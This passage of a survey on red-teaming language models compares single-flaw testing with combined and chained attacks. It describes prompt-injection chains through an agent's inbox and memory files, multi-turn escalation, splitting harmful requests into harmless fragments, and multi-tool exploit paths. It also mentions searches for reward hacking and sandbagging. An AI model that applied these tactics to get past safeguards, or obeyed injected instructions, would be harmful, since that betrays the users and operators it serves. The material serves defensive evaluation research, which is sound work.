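The models in these before-and-after tests have 1 to 13 billion parameters, and companies now deploy much more capable ones. A larger model might have enough capacity to keep different risks separate, but the results so far don't clearly show this. The fairness defence that edits parameters raised failures on direct privacy questions by twice as many points on Llama 3.1 8B as on Llama 3.2 1B, but other side effects were smaller or reversed on the 8B model. Two models from different releases are also too few to show a trend.

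*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested eight commercial models and 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It concludes that further training, and training a model to imitate another, can systematically weaken safety. Side effects are therefore plausible in larger models, but the finding concerns only safety, so it doesn't show what a privacy or fairness defence would do.

*aiXamine* (2026) covers more kinds of risk, with 46 tests on over 120 models. Models with stricter safety behaviour also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as in the bakery's problem with questions about nuts. Privacy was almost unrelated to the other dimensions, which seems to contradict CrossRiskEval, where fairness defences often made privacy worse.

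Repairs can have large side effects even when the correlation across models is weak, because comparing different models doesn't measure how a repair changes each one. Suppose a safety defence makes privacy much worse on half of all models and much better on the other half. Safer models would then have neither better nor worse privacy on average, even though every repair had a large side effect. The near-even split between increases and decreases in the researchers' own 18 models suggests that something like this could be happening. A developer therefore can't use a weak correlation across models as a reason to skip privacy tests after a safety update.

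## Chains in which one failure leads to the next

Suppose a bakery lets its chatbot read the staff inbox and send emails. An outsider who wants the secret spice mix recipe sends an invoice with an instruction hidden in its text. The attack works only if the chatbot treats the hidden instruction as part of its job, opens the recipe file, and then emails the recipe to a stranger.

A tester who checks each stage alone might find that the chatbot obeys hidden instructions 40% of the time, opens the recipe file without a good reason 30% of the time, and sends an open file to a stranger 20% of the time. If the stages were independent, the whole chain would succeed 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 2.4% of the time. But a chatbot that has accepted the instruction may treat everything after it as part of the same job. The tester should therefore measure each stage after the earlier ones have succeeded:

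$$P(\text{chain}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2)$$

The last two terms are conditional success rates. If they are 70% and 60%, the chain succeeds 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 16.8% of the time. Out of 1,000 invoices, 168 would cause a leak, seven times the 24 estimated from the isolated tests.

This calculation applies only if the attacker needs every stage. An attacker who could go straight to the last stage would succeed 20% of the time, more often than by going through the whole chain. The outsider can't do that because the recipe file isn't open to outsiders.

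A high conditional rate also doesn't prove that one failure caused the next. Suppose half of all invoices are cleverly written and get through each stage 60% of the time, while the other half never do. Each stage then succeeds 30% of the time overall. But any invoice that passes the first stage must be cleverly written, so it passes the second 60% of the time, even though neither stage affects the other. The tester still has to compare how often the later failure occurs with and without the first, and can force the first by, for instance, planting the instruction in the chatbot's memory.

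### Conversations that escalate

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, each going a little further than the last. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) explains that these attacks are hard to stop because individual messages can look fairly harmless.

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced HARM, an early automated test of this kind. The researchers divided eight broad kinds of risk into 2,255 specific topics, mostly with GPT-4's help, and combined these topics with six styles of question, such as role-play and moral dilemmas. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote about 128,000 opening questions.

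To continue the conversations, they trained an attacker model on the human attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had released, teaching it to write the next message as a human red-teamer would. The attacker started from 2,000 of the opening questions and talked to six small open models for five rounds, while another model scored the safety of each reply. Four models became less safe on average with every round. The other two, Mistral 7B and Zephyr, got worse and then partly recovered.

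HARM also reports a flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score *r* drops sharply between one reply and the next:

$$r_i - r_{i+1} \ge \tau$$

The threshold *τ* sets how large the drop must be. Models with more safety training generally flipped less often. The researchers then retrained the attacker on the messages that had drawn the worst replies from three of the more resistant models, and all three flipped more often.

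This measure can miss a slow escalation. With a threshold of 6, a conversation whose safety score drops 2 points in each of four steps never counts as flipped, although the last reply is 8 points less safe than the first. A flip also doesn't show that an earlier reply led to the later failure, because the attacker may have asked a worse question.

*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It tests single prompts and longer conversations with the same harmful aims, and finds that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns rises. But a different attack program wrote the single prompts, so the method varies as well as the number of turns. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* cites work showing that attackers can compress these conversations into one prompt. If the compressed version works equally well, the attack doesn't depend on the model's earlier replies,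 so it is a combination of techniques rather than a chain.

An average over many attacks can hide which attacks benefit from extra turns. *APort Vault* (2026) counts unauthorised transfers by agents that make payments. Across six categories of attack, single messages caused 10 transfers in about 36,600 attempts, while longer conversations caused 130 in about 34,900, a rate almost fourteen times as high. However, 112 of the 130 transfers came from one category, in which attackers supply forged data. Without that category, the rate only doubled, from 9 in 34,500 to 18 in 32,700, and chance could explain much of that increase.

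Such studies are hard to compare because their procedures differ. *MT-JailBench* (2026) held the number of turns and retries fixed and found that measured success still changed substantially with the judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether they reset the conversation between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. The definition of success matters most for chains, because a study that counts any harmful reply as success may never check whether the attacker reached the goal.

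### Harmful requests split into harmless parts

An attacker can also divide a harmful request into parts that look harmless. The failure may appear only when someone combines the answers, so testing each part separately can miss it.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. The control prompts contained each request word for word. Three other versions split the request into fragments, none of which stated it in full. The first had two fragments that fitted together directly, the second had three that the model had to link in order, and the third had four that left out an idea the model had to infer. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which asked the model to describe the procedure that the facts implied.

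The researchers also varied how much unrelated text surrounded the fragments, from none to 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The four conditions and three lengths produced 1,200 test cases. The table shows the average share of safe replies.

| How the prompt gives the request | No extra text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
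| Three linked fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with a missing idea | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request had a much larger effect than adding text. With no extra text, splitting lowered the share of safe replies by 40 to 48 points. Adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 12 to 15 points for split requests, but by only 5 for complete ones.

A reply counted as safe unless the judge gave it the maximum score of 5 for fulfilling the request. Safe replies therefore include partial answers as well as refusals, so the models may have refused even less often than the table suggests.

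To check whether the models answered split harmful requests because they couldn't piece them together, Fu and colleagues gave some of them harmless requests split in the same way. One open model, GPT-oss-20b, reconstructed 95% to 100% of these. With four fragments and 64,000 tokens, it got every harmless request right but gave safe replies to only 40% of the harmful ones. It could evidently understand the combined fragments, but it often didn't refuse when the resulting request was harmful.

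On the larger GPT-oss-120b, again with 64,000 tokens, the share of safe replies rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. This may be because models recognise harm more often when they reason for longer. In tests with 16,000 tokens, the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b failed to identify the harm in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. One safety training method designed for reasoning models raised the share of safe replies to split requests from 34% to 82% on a small model, but refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 2% to 41%.

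Models also differed widely. With 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 replied safely to 75–82% of split requests, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 2–14%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are better evidence of the weakness itself than of how common it is now.

Fu and colleagues put all the fragments in one prompt. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, instead gave an agent the parts as separate tasks. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks involving tools such as databases and messaging systems. A language model splits each task into smaller ones, six on average. The tested agents refused most of the complete tasks but far fewer of the parts.

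Three safety classifiers each rated about 97% of the parts as harmless when given each one alone. If a classifier's flags were independent across parts, it would flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks, since 1 − 0.97<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.17. But an attacker could send the parts from separate accounts or to different models, and then nobody else would see the whole sequence.

Smaller tasks are also easier, so a higher success rate on the parts could reflect competence as well as weaker safeguards. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a setup in which a weak model split up questions and a stronger model answered the parts. When the stronger model was willing to answer the original question directly, splitting made the results worse. This suggests that splitting helps mainly by avoiding a refusal, at least for answering questions. Agents that carry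 out long tasks may be different.

### Flaws that span several tools

Agents can pass data between tools, so a flaw may exist only in the path from one tool to another. For example, one tool downloads a file, another saves it and a third runs it. Each step makes sense if the user asked for a software fix, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's computer.

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for such paths. It first finds tools that could do serious damage, such as those that run code or change a database. It then works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach them, and a language model discards paths that no realistic task would follow. Next, the program writes a prompt that leads the agent along the path. If the agent leaves the path, the program uses the record of the agent's actions to repair the prompt. Finally,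 it sends test inputs along the path to see whether they have a dangerous effect.

The researchers applied ChainFuzzer to 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. It proposed 2,388 paths and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications. Of these flaws, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. A manual check of 200 proposed paths found that 183 were correct at every step.

Without the search for paths, ChainFuzzer found only 63 flaws. This is the number of flaws that need only one tool, so the result isn't an independent comparison with single-tool testing. The count of 365 flaws may overstate the number of separate repairs needed. Only 199 tools could do the final damage, so many flaws must share a final tool, and fixing that tool might close several paths.

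ChainFuzzer shows that a path can be exploited but doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Repairing the prompts raised the share of runs in which the agent followed the intended path from 27% to 95%. Altering the test inputs to get past refusals raised the inputs' success rate from 18% to 89%. But the second test used only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, so 89% isn't the chance that a newly proposed path is exploitable. The 365 confirmed flaws amount to about 15% of the 2,388 proposed paths.

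*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) examines how an injected instruction can lead to a data leak in ChatGPT. An instruction on a web page redirected the chatbot in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). In a separate demonstration, the chatbot went on to misuse its web tool and reveal an invented person's birthday. The researchers assessed the full chain qualitatively, so the 72% applies only to the first stage. The two experiments used different versions of ChatGPT.

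### Lists of stages and layers

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks like these as malware that runs through prompts, and divides them into seven stages. The attacker gets malicious text into the system, overcomes the model's refusals, finds out what the system can reach, and stores the text in memory or documents. The attacker may then send new instructions and spread the attack to other systems before doing the intended damage.

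Researchers sorted 36 studies and incidents from 2023 to early 2026 by the stages each one reached. Their paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages. The introduction reports at least 15, but the paper's table supports the higher figure. No attack in the table reached more than five stages. The early attacks had two or three, and many later ones had four or five. That growth makes sense because newer applications have more tools and longer memories, but the researchers chose prominent cases, not a random sample.

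The list can't provide success rates because it contains only attacks that worked. If ten attackers tried to store instructions in an agent's memory and one succeeded, only the success would appear. Brodt and colleagues also say that attackers may skip or merge stages. The one strict dependency they identify is that an attacker can't keep sending new orders unless the malicious text persists. This shows which stage must come first, but not how much completing it raises the chance of the next.

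Layer-by-layer testing examines a system one component at a time, rather than one stage of an attack at a time. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), by Yang, Zheng and colleagues at Tencent, presents AI-Infra-Guard, which covers four layers. It checks the installed components of the underlying software against more than 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities, and uses a language model to inspect the code and descriptions of the agent's tools. It also tests the running agent in multi-turn conversations and tries jailbreaks on the model itself.

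This division makes sense because different kinds of flaw need different evidence. A rule can detect an outdated program but not a dangerous answer from a model. For the bakery, such a suite might report that the chatbot obeys hidden instructions, has access to the recipe file and can email strangers. Someone would still have to test whether the first failure makes the others more likely. The promptware model helps testers choose which sequences to try, and layer-by-layer testing finds weaknesses that could form part of them, but neither measures how likely a step is to succeed once the earlier ones have.

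### Forcing the first failure

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of conditional success. The researchers tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps files about its owner, its memories and its skills between sessions. Their attacks first changed one of these files, then made a request in a later session that could lead to harm, such as leaking private documents or deleting emails. The agent ran on a real computer with test accounts, and the researchers checked whether the harmful action had taken place.

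They measured how often the agent accepted each malicious change. In separate runs, they made the change themselves and measured how often the harmful action followed. They also ran the 12 harmful scenarios with no malicious change. The table shows the results for changes to the files about the owner and the agent's own rules. The fifth column is the acceptance rate multiplied by the rate of harmful action with no change, which is what an isolated test would give.

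| Model | Accepts the change | Harm with no change | Harm after a forced change | Chain expected from isolated tests | Chain as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 26.7% | 93.1% | 23.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 36.7% | 91.5% | 31.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 25.0% | 76.2% | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 10.0% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 33.1% |

Isolated tests would understate the chain's success rate by a factor of 2.4 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.1 on Opus 4.6. The relative error is largest for the most cautious model, because its low rate of harm under normal conditions hides how much a malicious change affects it.

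Forcing the change removes the selection problem in the invoice example because the researchers didn't limit the later test to cases where the agent had accepted the change. But the forced rates don't exactly predict the full chain's results. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the acceptance rate by the forced rate gives 73%, ten points above the 63% measured for the full chain. The agent may have recorded the change less clearly than the researchers did when they planted it.

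The comparison with no change also has a weakness. Some later requests refer to information that only the malicious change supplies, such as where to send a file. An agent without that information would have to ask for it, and Wang and colleagues count any such question as successful resistance. Part of the increase may therefore come from the malicious change supplying a missing detail rather than weakening the agent's judgement. Testing a harmless change that supplies the same kind of detail would help separate these effects.

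A later stage may also bypass the model's judgement. When the researchers installed a skill with harmful written instructions, Opus 4.6 carried them out 3.3% of the time. When they hid harmful code in a script that came with the skill, the attack succeeded every time, because the script ran without the model reading it. A tester who measured only how well Opus 4.6 refuses written instructions would have missed this failure.

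Since a chain needs every stage, blocking the first should stop the rest. The researchers tried this by telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its files. The average share of malicious changes it accepted fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate updates it accepted fell from 100% to about 6%. The agent had mostly stopped updating its files and hadn't learned to tell malicious changes from legitimate ones.

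### Longer chains

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) also define a chain's success as the product of its steps' conditional success rates. They tested 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models and report that single attacks succeeded about half the time and five-step chains 91% to 96% of the time. In one set-up, success rose from 35% with one step to 95% with five.

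These results don't fit the formula easily. A chain that needs every step can't succeed more often than its first step, because a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors. If the five-step attacks succeeded 95% of the time, either their first step worked at least that often or the researchers counted some partly completed chains as successes. The second explanation seems more likely, because agents in the same set-up refused 32% of the five-step attacks. The two rates add up to 127%, so some attacks must count as both successes and refusals. The figures may show that longer attacks are dangerous, but they aren't products of conditional rates.

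In the same study, combining attacks raised their success rate from 56% to 70% when the model and its tools ran as one tightly connected system. But it lowered the rate from 60% to 51% under the Model Context Protocol, a standard that separates the model from its tools. The researchers suggest that this separation made it harder for one failure to spread.

In other experiments, attacks succeeded less often as chains got longer. *SynChain* (2026) attacked agents that operate a computer and succeeded about 98% of the time with one link, but its success rate collapsed beyond three links. At every extra step, the agent has to retrieve the malicious instruction, keep it in view and act on it, and any of these can fail. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the odds of success fell about threefold for each step that the instruction was delayed, up to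 the third. When the instruction came at the fourth or fifth step, the attack failed in all 20 scenarios.

Adding a step to a chain can make the chain harder to complete and isolated tests less accurate. Suppose the outsider also needs the bakery's chatbot to delete the email it sent, so that the staff don't notice. The chatbot does this 10% of the time when tested alone, but 90% of the time after the first three failures. The longer chain succeeds 15.1% of the time, down from 16.8%. The rate predicted from isolated tests is now 0.24%, which understates the risk by a factor of 63 instead of 7.

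## Coverage and realism compared with single-flaw testing

Testing flaws one at a time takes few resources and gives results that are easy to interpret, but it can understate the risk of a chain of flaws many times over. Testing combinations and chains takes more resources. To decide whether to run these tests, a developer needs to know how much of a model's behaviour they cover and whether real attackers would do the same things.

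### What coverage measures count

Red-teamers use several measures of coverage, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories reached | Categories with at least one failure | One failure counts as much as fifty |
| Distinct failures | Failures left after merging duplicates | The total depends on the rule for merging |
| Diversity of wording | How little the prompts' words and sentences resemble each other | Different words can ask for the same thing |
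| Diversity of topic | How much the harmful aims differ | How a prompt gets past a refusal |
| Diversity of tactic | How many techniques the prompts use | Which techniques occur together |

A suite can score well on every row without testing any interaction. Suppose the bakery has six secrets, and its tester knows ten techniques. The tester writes one prompt for each of the 60 pairings of a secret with a technique, all in different words, and the chatbot gives away each secret at least once. The suite scores very well on every measure, but no prompt combines two techniques, so the tester never tries the crossword clue in Welsh.

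Adding combinations to the suite wouldn't solve the problem, because a combination scores the same on these measures whether or not one of its parts would have worked alone. A better measure for coupled flaws would count the requests on which a combination succeeds and every part fails when tried alone. Testers would need to try each part several times. A technique that works 30% of the time fails on the first attempt 70% of the time, but ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

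### A search across six categories

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes coverage a condition of the search. Its main target is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and it looks for six kinds of failure. They include reward hacking (meeting the stated measure of success without doing the task), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and misuse of tools. A language model writes prompts for each category, and the program mutates the promising ones. A detector scores every reply from 0 to 1 in each category. The search must keep the following coverage score above a set level:

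$$C(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{p \in A} V_j(p) > \tau_j\Big]$$

*A* is the set of prompts, *k* is the number of categories, and *V<sub>j</sub>*(*p*) is the score that the reply to prompt *p* receives in category *j*. The bracket equals 1 if any prompt's score passes the threshold *τ<sub>j</sub>*, so failures in four of six categories give a coverage of 0.67. With the condition, the search found 47 failures across all six categories, compared with 44 in only two categories without it.

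The researchers gave four other methods the same number of queries.

| Method | Distinct failures | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 |
| Templates from public benchmarks | 18 | 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated attack generator | 23 | 6 |
| Learning-based search | 47 | 6 |

The paper's headline figure, a discovery rate 3.9 times that of manual testing, is 47 divided by 12. The search found about twice as many failures as AdvPrompter, the best automated baseline. The top three methods reached the same number of categories.

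The paper defines the discovery rate as failures found per unit of time, but the program can process about 120 prompts a minute. Three people working the same number of hours could hardly run as many queries, so 3.9 makes more sense as a ratio per query. The two strongest baselines also come from jailbreak research, while a model can reward hack or sandbag when given a harmless task. A generator built to look for those failures might have come closer to 47.

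The detector's 89% accuracy is less reassuring if real failures are rare. If 47 of the search's 1,000 prompts produced a real failure, a detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. A detector that misclassified 11% of harmful replies and 11% of harmless ones would catch about 42 of the failures and raise about 105 false alarms. Experts checked the findings, which should keep false alarms out of the total but can't recover failures the detector missed. Accuracy is also a poor measure of coverage. A version of the system that used only pattern matching was 92% accurate but found only 22 failures in three categories.

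The paper's account of what each component contributes is unreliable. Two of its tables give different results for the full system without the mutation step. One reports 35 failures and 88% accuracy, and the other reports 42 failures and 76% accuracy. The second pair of figures also appears as the result of removing a different component, so one of the rows is probably a mistake.

Doubling the limit to 2,000 prompts added only two failures. The model may have had few left to find, or the search may have stopped producing new kinds of prompts. The main counts come from one model, and the researchers used smaller runs on Llama 2 13B and Claude 2 only to check the trend. The search adds up the scores for the six categories without testing whether one failure makes another more likely, so it gives no evidence about coupled flaws.

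### More topics

Attack prompts can vary in wording but still repeat the same topic. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined CALM, an earlier attacker whose training rewards varied words and sentences, and found that it repeatedly wrote about assassins when attacking GPT-4o.

To detect this kind of repetition, the researchers took embeddings from Llama Guard, which has to represent the kind of harm in a text in order to classify it. The topic diversity of a successful attack *x* is

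$$D_{\text{topic}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the embedding of the prompt and its reply, and *N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) contains the *k* successful attacks closest to it. If all those attacks have the same embedding as *x*, the score is zero.

In a check of the topic diversity measure, sets of prompts that put a single harmful topic into many templates scored only 0.03 to 0.05, although their sentence diversity was 0.26 to 0.50. Topic diversity rose to between 0.11 and 0.15 for prompts that put many topics into one template. The measure therefore responds mainly to the topic.

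RedTopic trains an attacker to write harmful prompts that vary in topic and fit everyday situations. Each method in the table made 10,240 attempts on GPT-4o. The last column shows the success rate, in percent, multiplied by topic diversity.

| Attacker | Success rate | Topic diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| CALM with a reward for topic diversity | 51.8% | 0.04 | 1.9 |
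| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.14 | 3.2 |

CALM's success rate is 3.5 times RedTopic's, but RedTopic's combined score is 3.7 times CALM's. Ding and colleagues interpret the combined score as the number of distinct weaknesses found per 100 attempts, which is generous because an average distance isn't a count. CALM had about 8,500 successes to RedTopic's 2,400, and points tend to have closer neighbours when there are more of them in the same space. That probably can't explain a thirteenfold gap in topic diversity, but comparing equal numbers of successes would settle the question.

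For work on coupled flaws, the larger problem is that covering more topics and testing interactions require the same limited queries. Measuring an interaction between two techniques requires sending each request in four versions, which count as near-duplicates in a measure of topic diversity. With 10,240 attempts, a tester could try 10,240 topics once each or test one pair of techniques on 2,560 requests.

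### More kinds of attacker

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) vary the attacker instead of the topic. Their system, PCAP, generates six personas, such as a doctor or a curious student, and rewrites each harmful request to suit each one. It also assigns every persona two strategies from a list of twelve and runs a separate search for each persona. The searches use TAP, an earlier program that branches out from its best prompts and drops the weakest.

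The test used 50 requests from AdvBench and targeted GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model related to the one in the six-category search. PCAP succeeded more often than TAP with all five models that wrote the attacks, but it also used more queries. As a simple check, the middle columns below estimate what running TAP twice would achieve, assuming every request is equally hard. If some are harder than others, a second run helps less, so these success rates are upper limits.

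| Model writing the attacks | TAP | Queries | TAP twice, at best | Queries, at most | PCAP | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 82% | 112 | 97.3% | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 98.7% | 74 | 98.7% | 169 |

PCAP clearly beats a second run of TAP when Llama writes the attacks, but when Granite writes them, a second run of TAP might do as well with less than half the queries.

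The researchers also tested the personas and the strategies separately. On Llama, the strategies alone raised the success rate by 34.7 points, most of the total gain of 39.6. The personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per request. They added 1.42 on their own and the strategies added very little, but the two together added 2.26. This is synergy by the additive rule, but between two parts of a generator rather than two techniques in a prompt.

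The paper's abstract reports two to six times more diverse prompts, but that range matches the increase in successful prompts per request, which is a count and doesn't measure how much the prompts differ. A language model also generates the personas, such as a doctor, so a wider range of personas doesn't guarantee a more realistic range of attackers.

### Whether the requests resemble real ones

Many red-teamers reuse harmful requests from other researchers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and so adopted the original researchers' definitions of harm. Only four collected conversations between people and models, the kind of data that WildTeaming takes from chat logs.

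Interviewees who reused datasets complained of repetition. One said that most sentences in BeaverTails, a common dataset, restate the same harmful actions. Another said much the same about AdvBench, which Bugnot and colleagues used to test their 132 pairs. Repetition makes results look more precise than they are. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in groups of four that always succeed or fail together, they would carry only as much information as 130 separate requests, and the true standard errors would be twice what the usual formula gives.

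Personal judgement also shapes the choice of requests. One interviewee concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another had to decide whether a question about smoking cannabis was harmful, when the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so practice at companies may differ.

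One interviewee first asks what the application is for, and so tests an insurance company's chatbot with different requests than they would use for a general assistant. Similarly, the bakery learns little from a standard set of questions about bombs. It needs to test requests for the spice mix, whether it tries techniques one at a time or together.

### What testers are told to look for

Different instructions to red-teamers can produce different results for the same model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 manual and automated exercises. Some instructions simply invited people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed and defined categories of harm.

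The researchers then ran an experiment with language models in place of human red-teamers. They rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at different levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An attacker model followed each version to write 100 prompts for each of five targets, or 22,500 attacks in all.

Instructions with examples led to a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. With only five original sets, other differences between them could explain part of these gaps. The effect of naming a harm more precisely depended on the harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest description to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with the broadest description to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7% with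 the most specific.

A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. These figures are rough because they come from three kinds of harm and five models. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded rather than which harms appeared. But the conclusion is still reasonable, because people told to look for physical harm are unlikely to report social bias.

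A fair comparison between single techniques and combinations therefore has to use the same instructions for both. If only the instructions for combinations included examples, a difference like the seven points in this study could be mistaken for synergy. The researchers' list of thirteen ways in which instructions vary, from length to payment, doesn't include whether red-teamers should combine techniques.

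### Whether real attackers combine techniques

The largest body of evidence from human attackers comes from Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in October and November 2024. Players prove their success by entering the password, which avoids most of the problems with judges.

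The researchers sorted the prompts into nine classes of technique, such as persuasion, obfuscation and asking for partial information. They note that prompts "do often combine multiple techniques". For example, a player who asks for a poem hinting at the password uses both fiction and partial information. People therefore combine techniques without a program's help, as the labelled conversations in *Guarding the Guardrails* also suggest.

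Pfister and colleagues calculated a success rate for each technique separately, after adjusting for the model and the defence, so the study doesn't estimate whether the combinations work better than their parts. They also published about 36,000 prompts with technique labels, which others could search for promising pairs. This wouldn't be a reliable test, because the set contains only the last prompt that each player sent at each level, and players stop when they win, so successes are overrepresented. Skilled players may also combine techniques more often and write better prompts anyway.

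Attackers don't always need to combine flaws. Majumdar and colleagues point to evidence that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. In the general chatbot version of Gandalf, the players who beat GPT-4 needed 1.4 prompts on average when it had no defence, but 87 when it had three defences at once. Few players got that far, so the figure of 87 is uncertain.

The three defences also stopped different attacks. When the researchers resubmitted players' final prompts to each defence separately, only 14.5% were blocked by all three. An attacker who faces all three at once may therefore need more than one technique, so combined tests are most realistic for well-defended systems. For a chatbot with no safeguards, combined tests mostly add complexity that a real attacker wouldn't need.

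### Whether the test matches deployment

Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players to one of three applications: a general chatbot, a chatbot restricted to one topic and a text summariser. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded about 20% of the time on the general chatbot and 50% on the summariser. The researchers explain that the summariser is supposed to treat the player's message as text to summarise, so an attacker first has to make it follow the message as an instruction. Obfuscated prompts were much less effective on the restricted chatbot, probably because it didn't classify them as on topic.

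How well an attack technique works can depend on the setting. A developer who tested techniques on a general chatbot, then dropped the weak ones before testing a summariser, could discard one of the most effective techniques against the summariser. Combination tests have the same weakness.

Conversation length is another mismatch. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 of whom worked on single prompts, although several thought longer conversations mattered. The single-prompt tests of combinations have the same limitation, and only tests of chains address it directly.

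Gandalf is limited because its players were trying to extract a harmless password for fun, and because the models they attacked (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4) are now several generations old. The data are better evidence about how people attack than about how current models respond.

### What single-flaw testing does better

If adding one technique to a request raises the success rate from 2% to 12%, and nothing else changes, the technique is the likely cause, and a developer can work on that weakness. When a prompt that combines six techniques succeeds, the developer can't tell which techniques were responsible. Removing them one at a time takes six more tests, and checking every subset takes 64.

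Single-flaw tests also need fewer prompts. Detecting that rise from 2% to 12%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 100 requests in each of two versions, or 200 prompts. Detecting a ten-point interaction in the earlier example took about 330 requests in each of four versions, or 1,320 prompts, almost seven times as many.

This advantage applies to measuring one technique. A two-by-two test can measure the average effects of two techniques more efficiently, because every prompt provides information about both. With 400 prompts, a tester measuring the techniques separately could send about 133 plain requests, 133 with technique A and 133 with technique B. A two-by-two test would use the same 400 prompts to compare 200 requests with A to 200 without it, and do the same for B. If the success rates are similar, the standard errors would be about 18% smaller. The average effects are misleading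 if the techniques interact strongly, but the two-by-two test can detect the interaction.

The difference in testing time is greatest for complete coverage. Testing each of FAR.AI's 23 core strategies alone on all 360 requests takes 8,280 prompts per model, or about eight seconds at a thousand prompts a second. At that speed, testing all the valid combinations would take more than a year.

Single-flaw testing is also easier to repeat, because a fixed list of single-technique prompts can run unchanged on every new version of a model. A change in the results then probably reflects a change in the model. A search that adapts to the target produces different prompts each time. Testers can partly avoid this problem by saving what the search finds, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* proposes turning confirmed failures into tests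 that developers rerun after each update.

### Choosing between them

The better choice depends on what the tester needs to know and how well defended the system is.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A new technique has appeared and nobody knows how well it works | Test it alone |
| A developer wants to compare many models cheaply | Single techniques |
| A model needs checking after every update | Single techniques and a saved set of known combinations |
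| A model resists every technique alone | Combinations |
| A system has several layers of defence | Combinations with a technique for each layer |
| A developer has just repaired one kind of failure | Several risk dimensions, before and after the repair, with probes that already work some of the time |
| An agent has tools or a lasting memory | Chains, with the first failure forced |

A tester looking for interactions should still begin with single techniques, because calculating an interaction requires their individual success rates. With ten techniques and 10,000 prompts, the tester could send 100 requests plain and with each technique, which takes 1,100 prompts. Testing all 45 pairs on the same requests, in one order each, takes another 4,500. That leaves enough to retest the three most promising pairs on 330 new requests, sending each request plain, with each technique alone, and with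 both, which takes 3,960 more. Techniques that fail alone should still be tested in pairs, since some may work only in combination.
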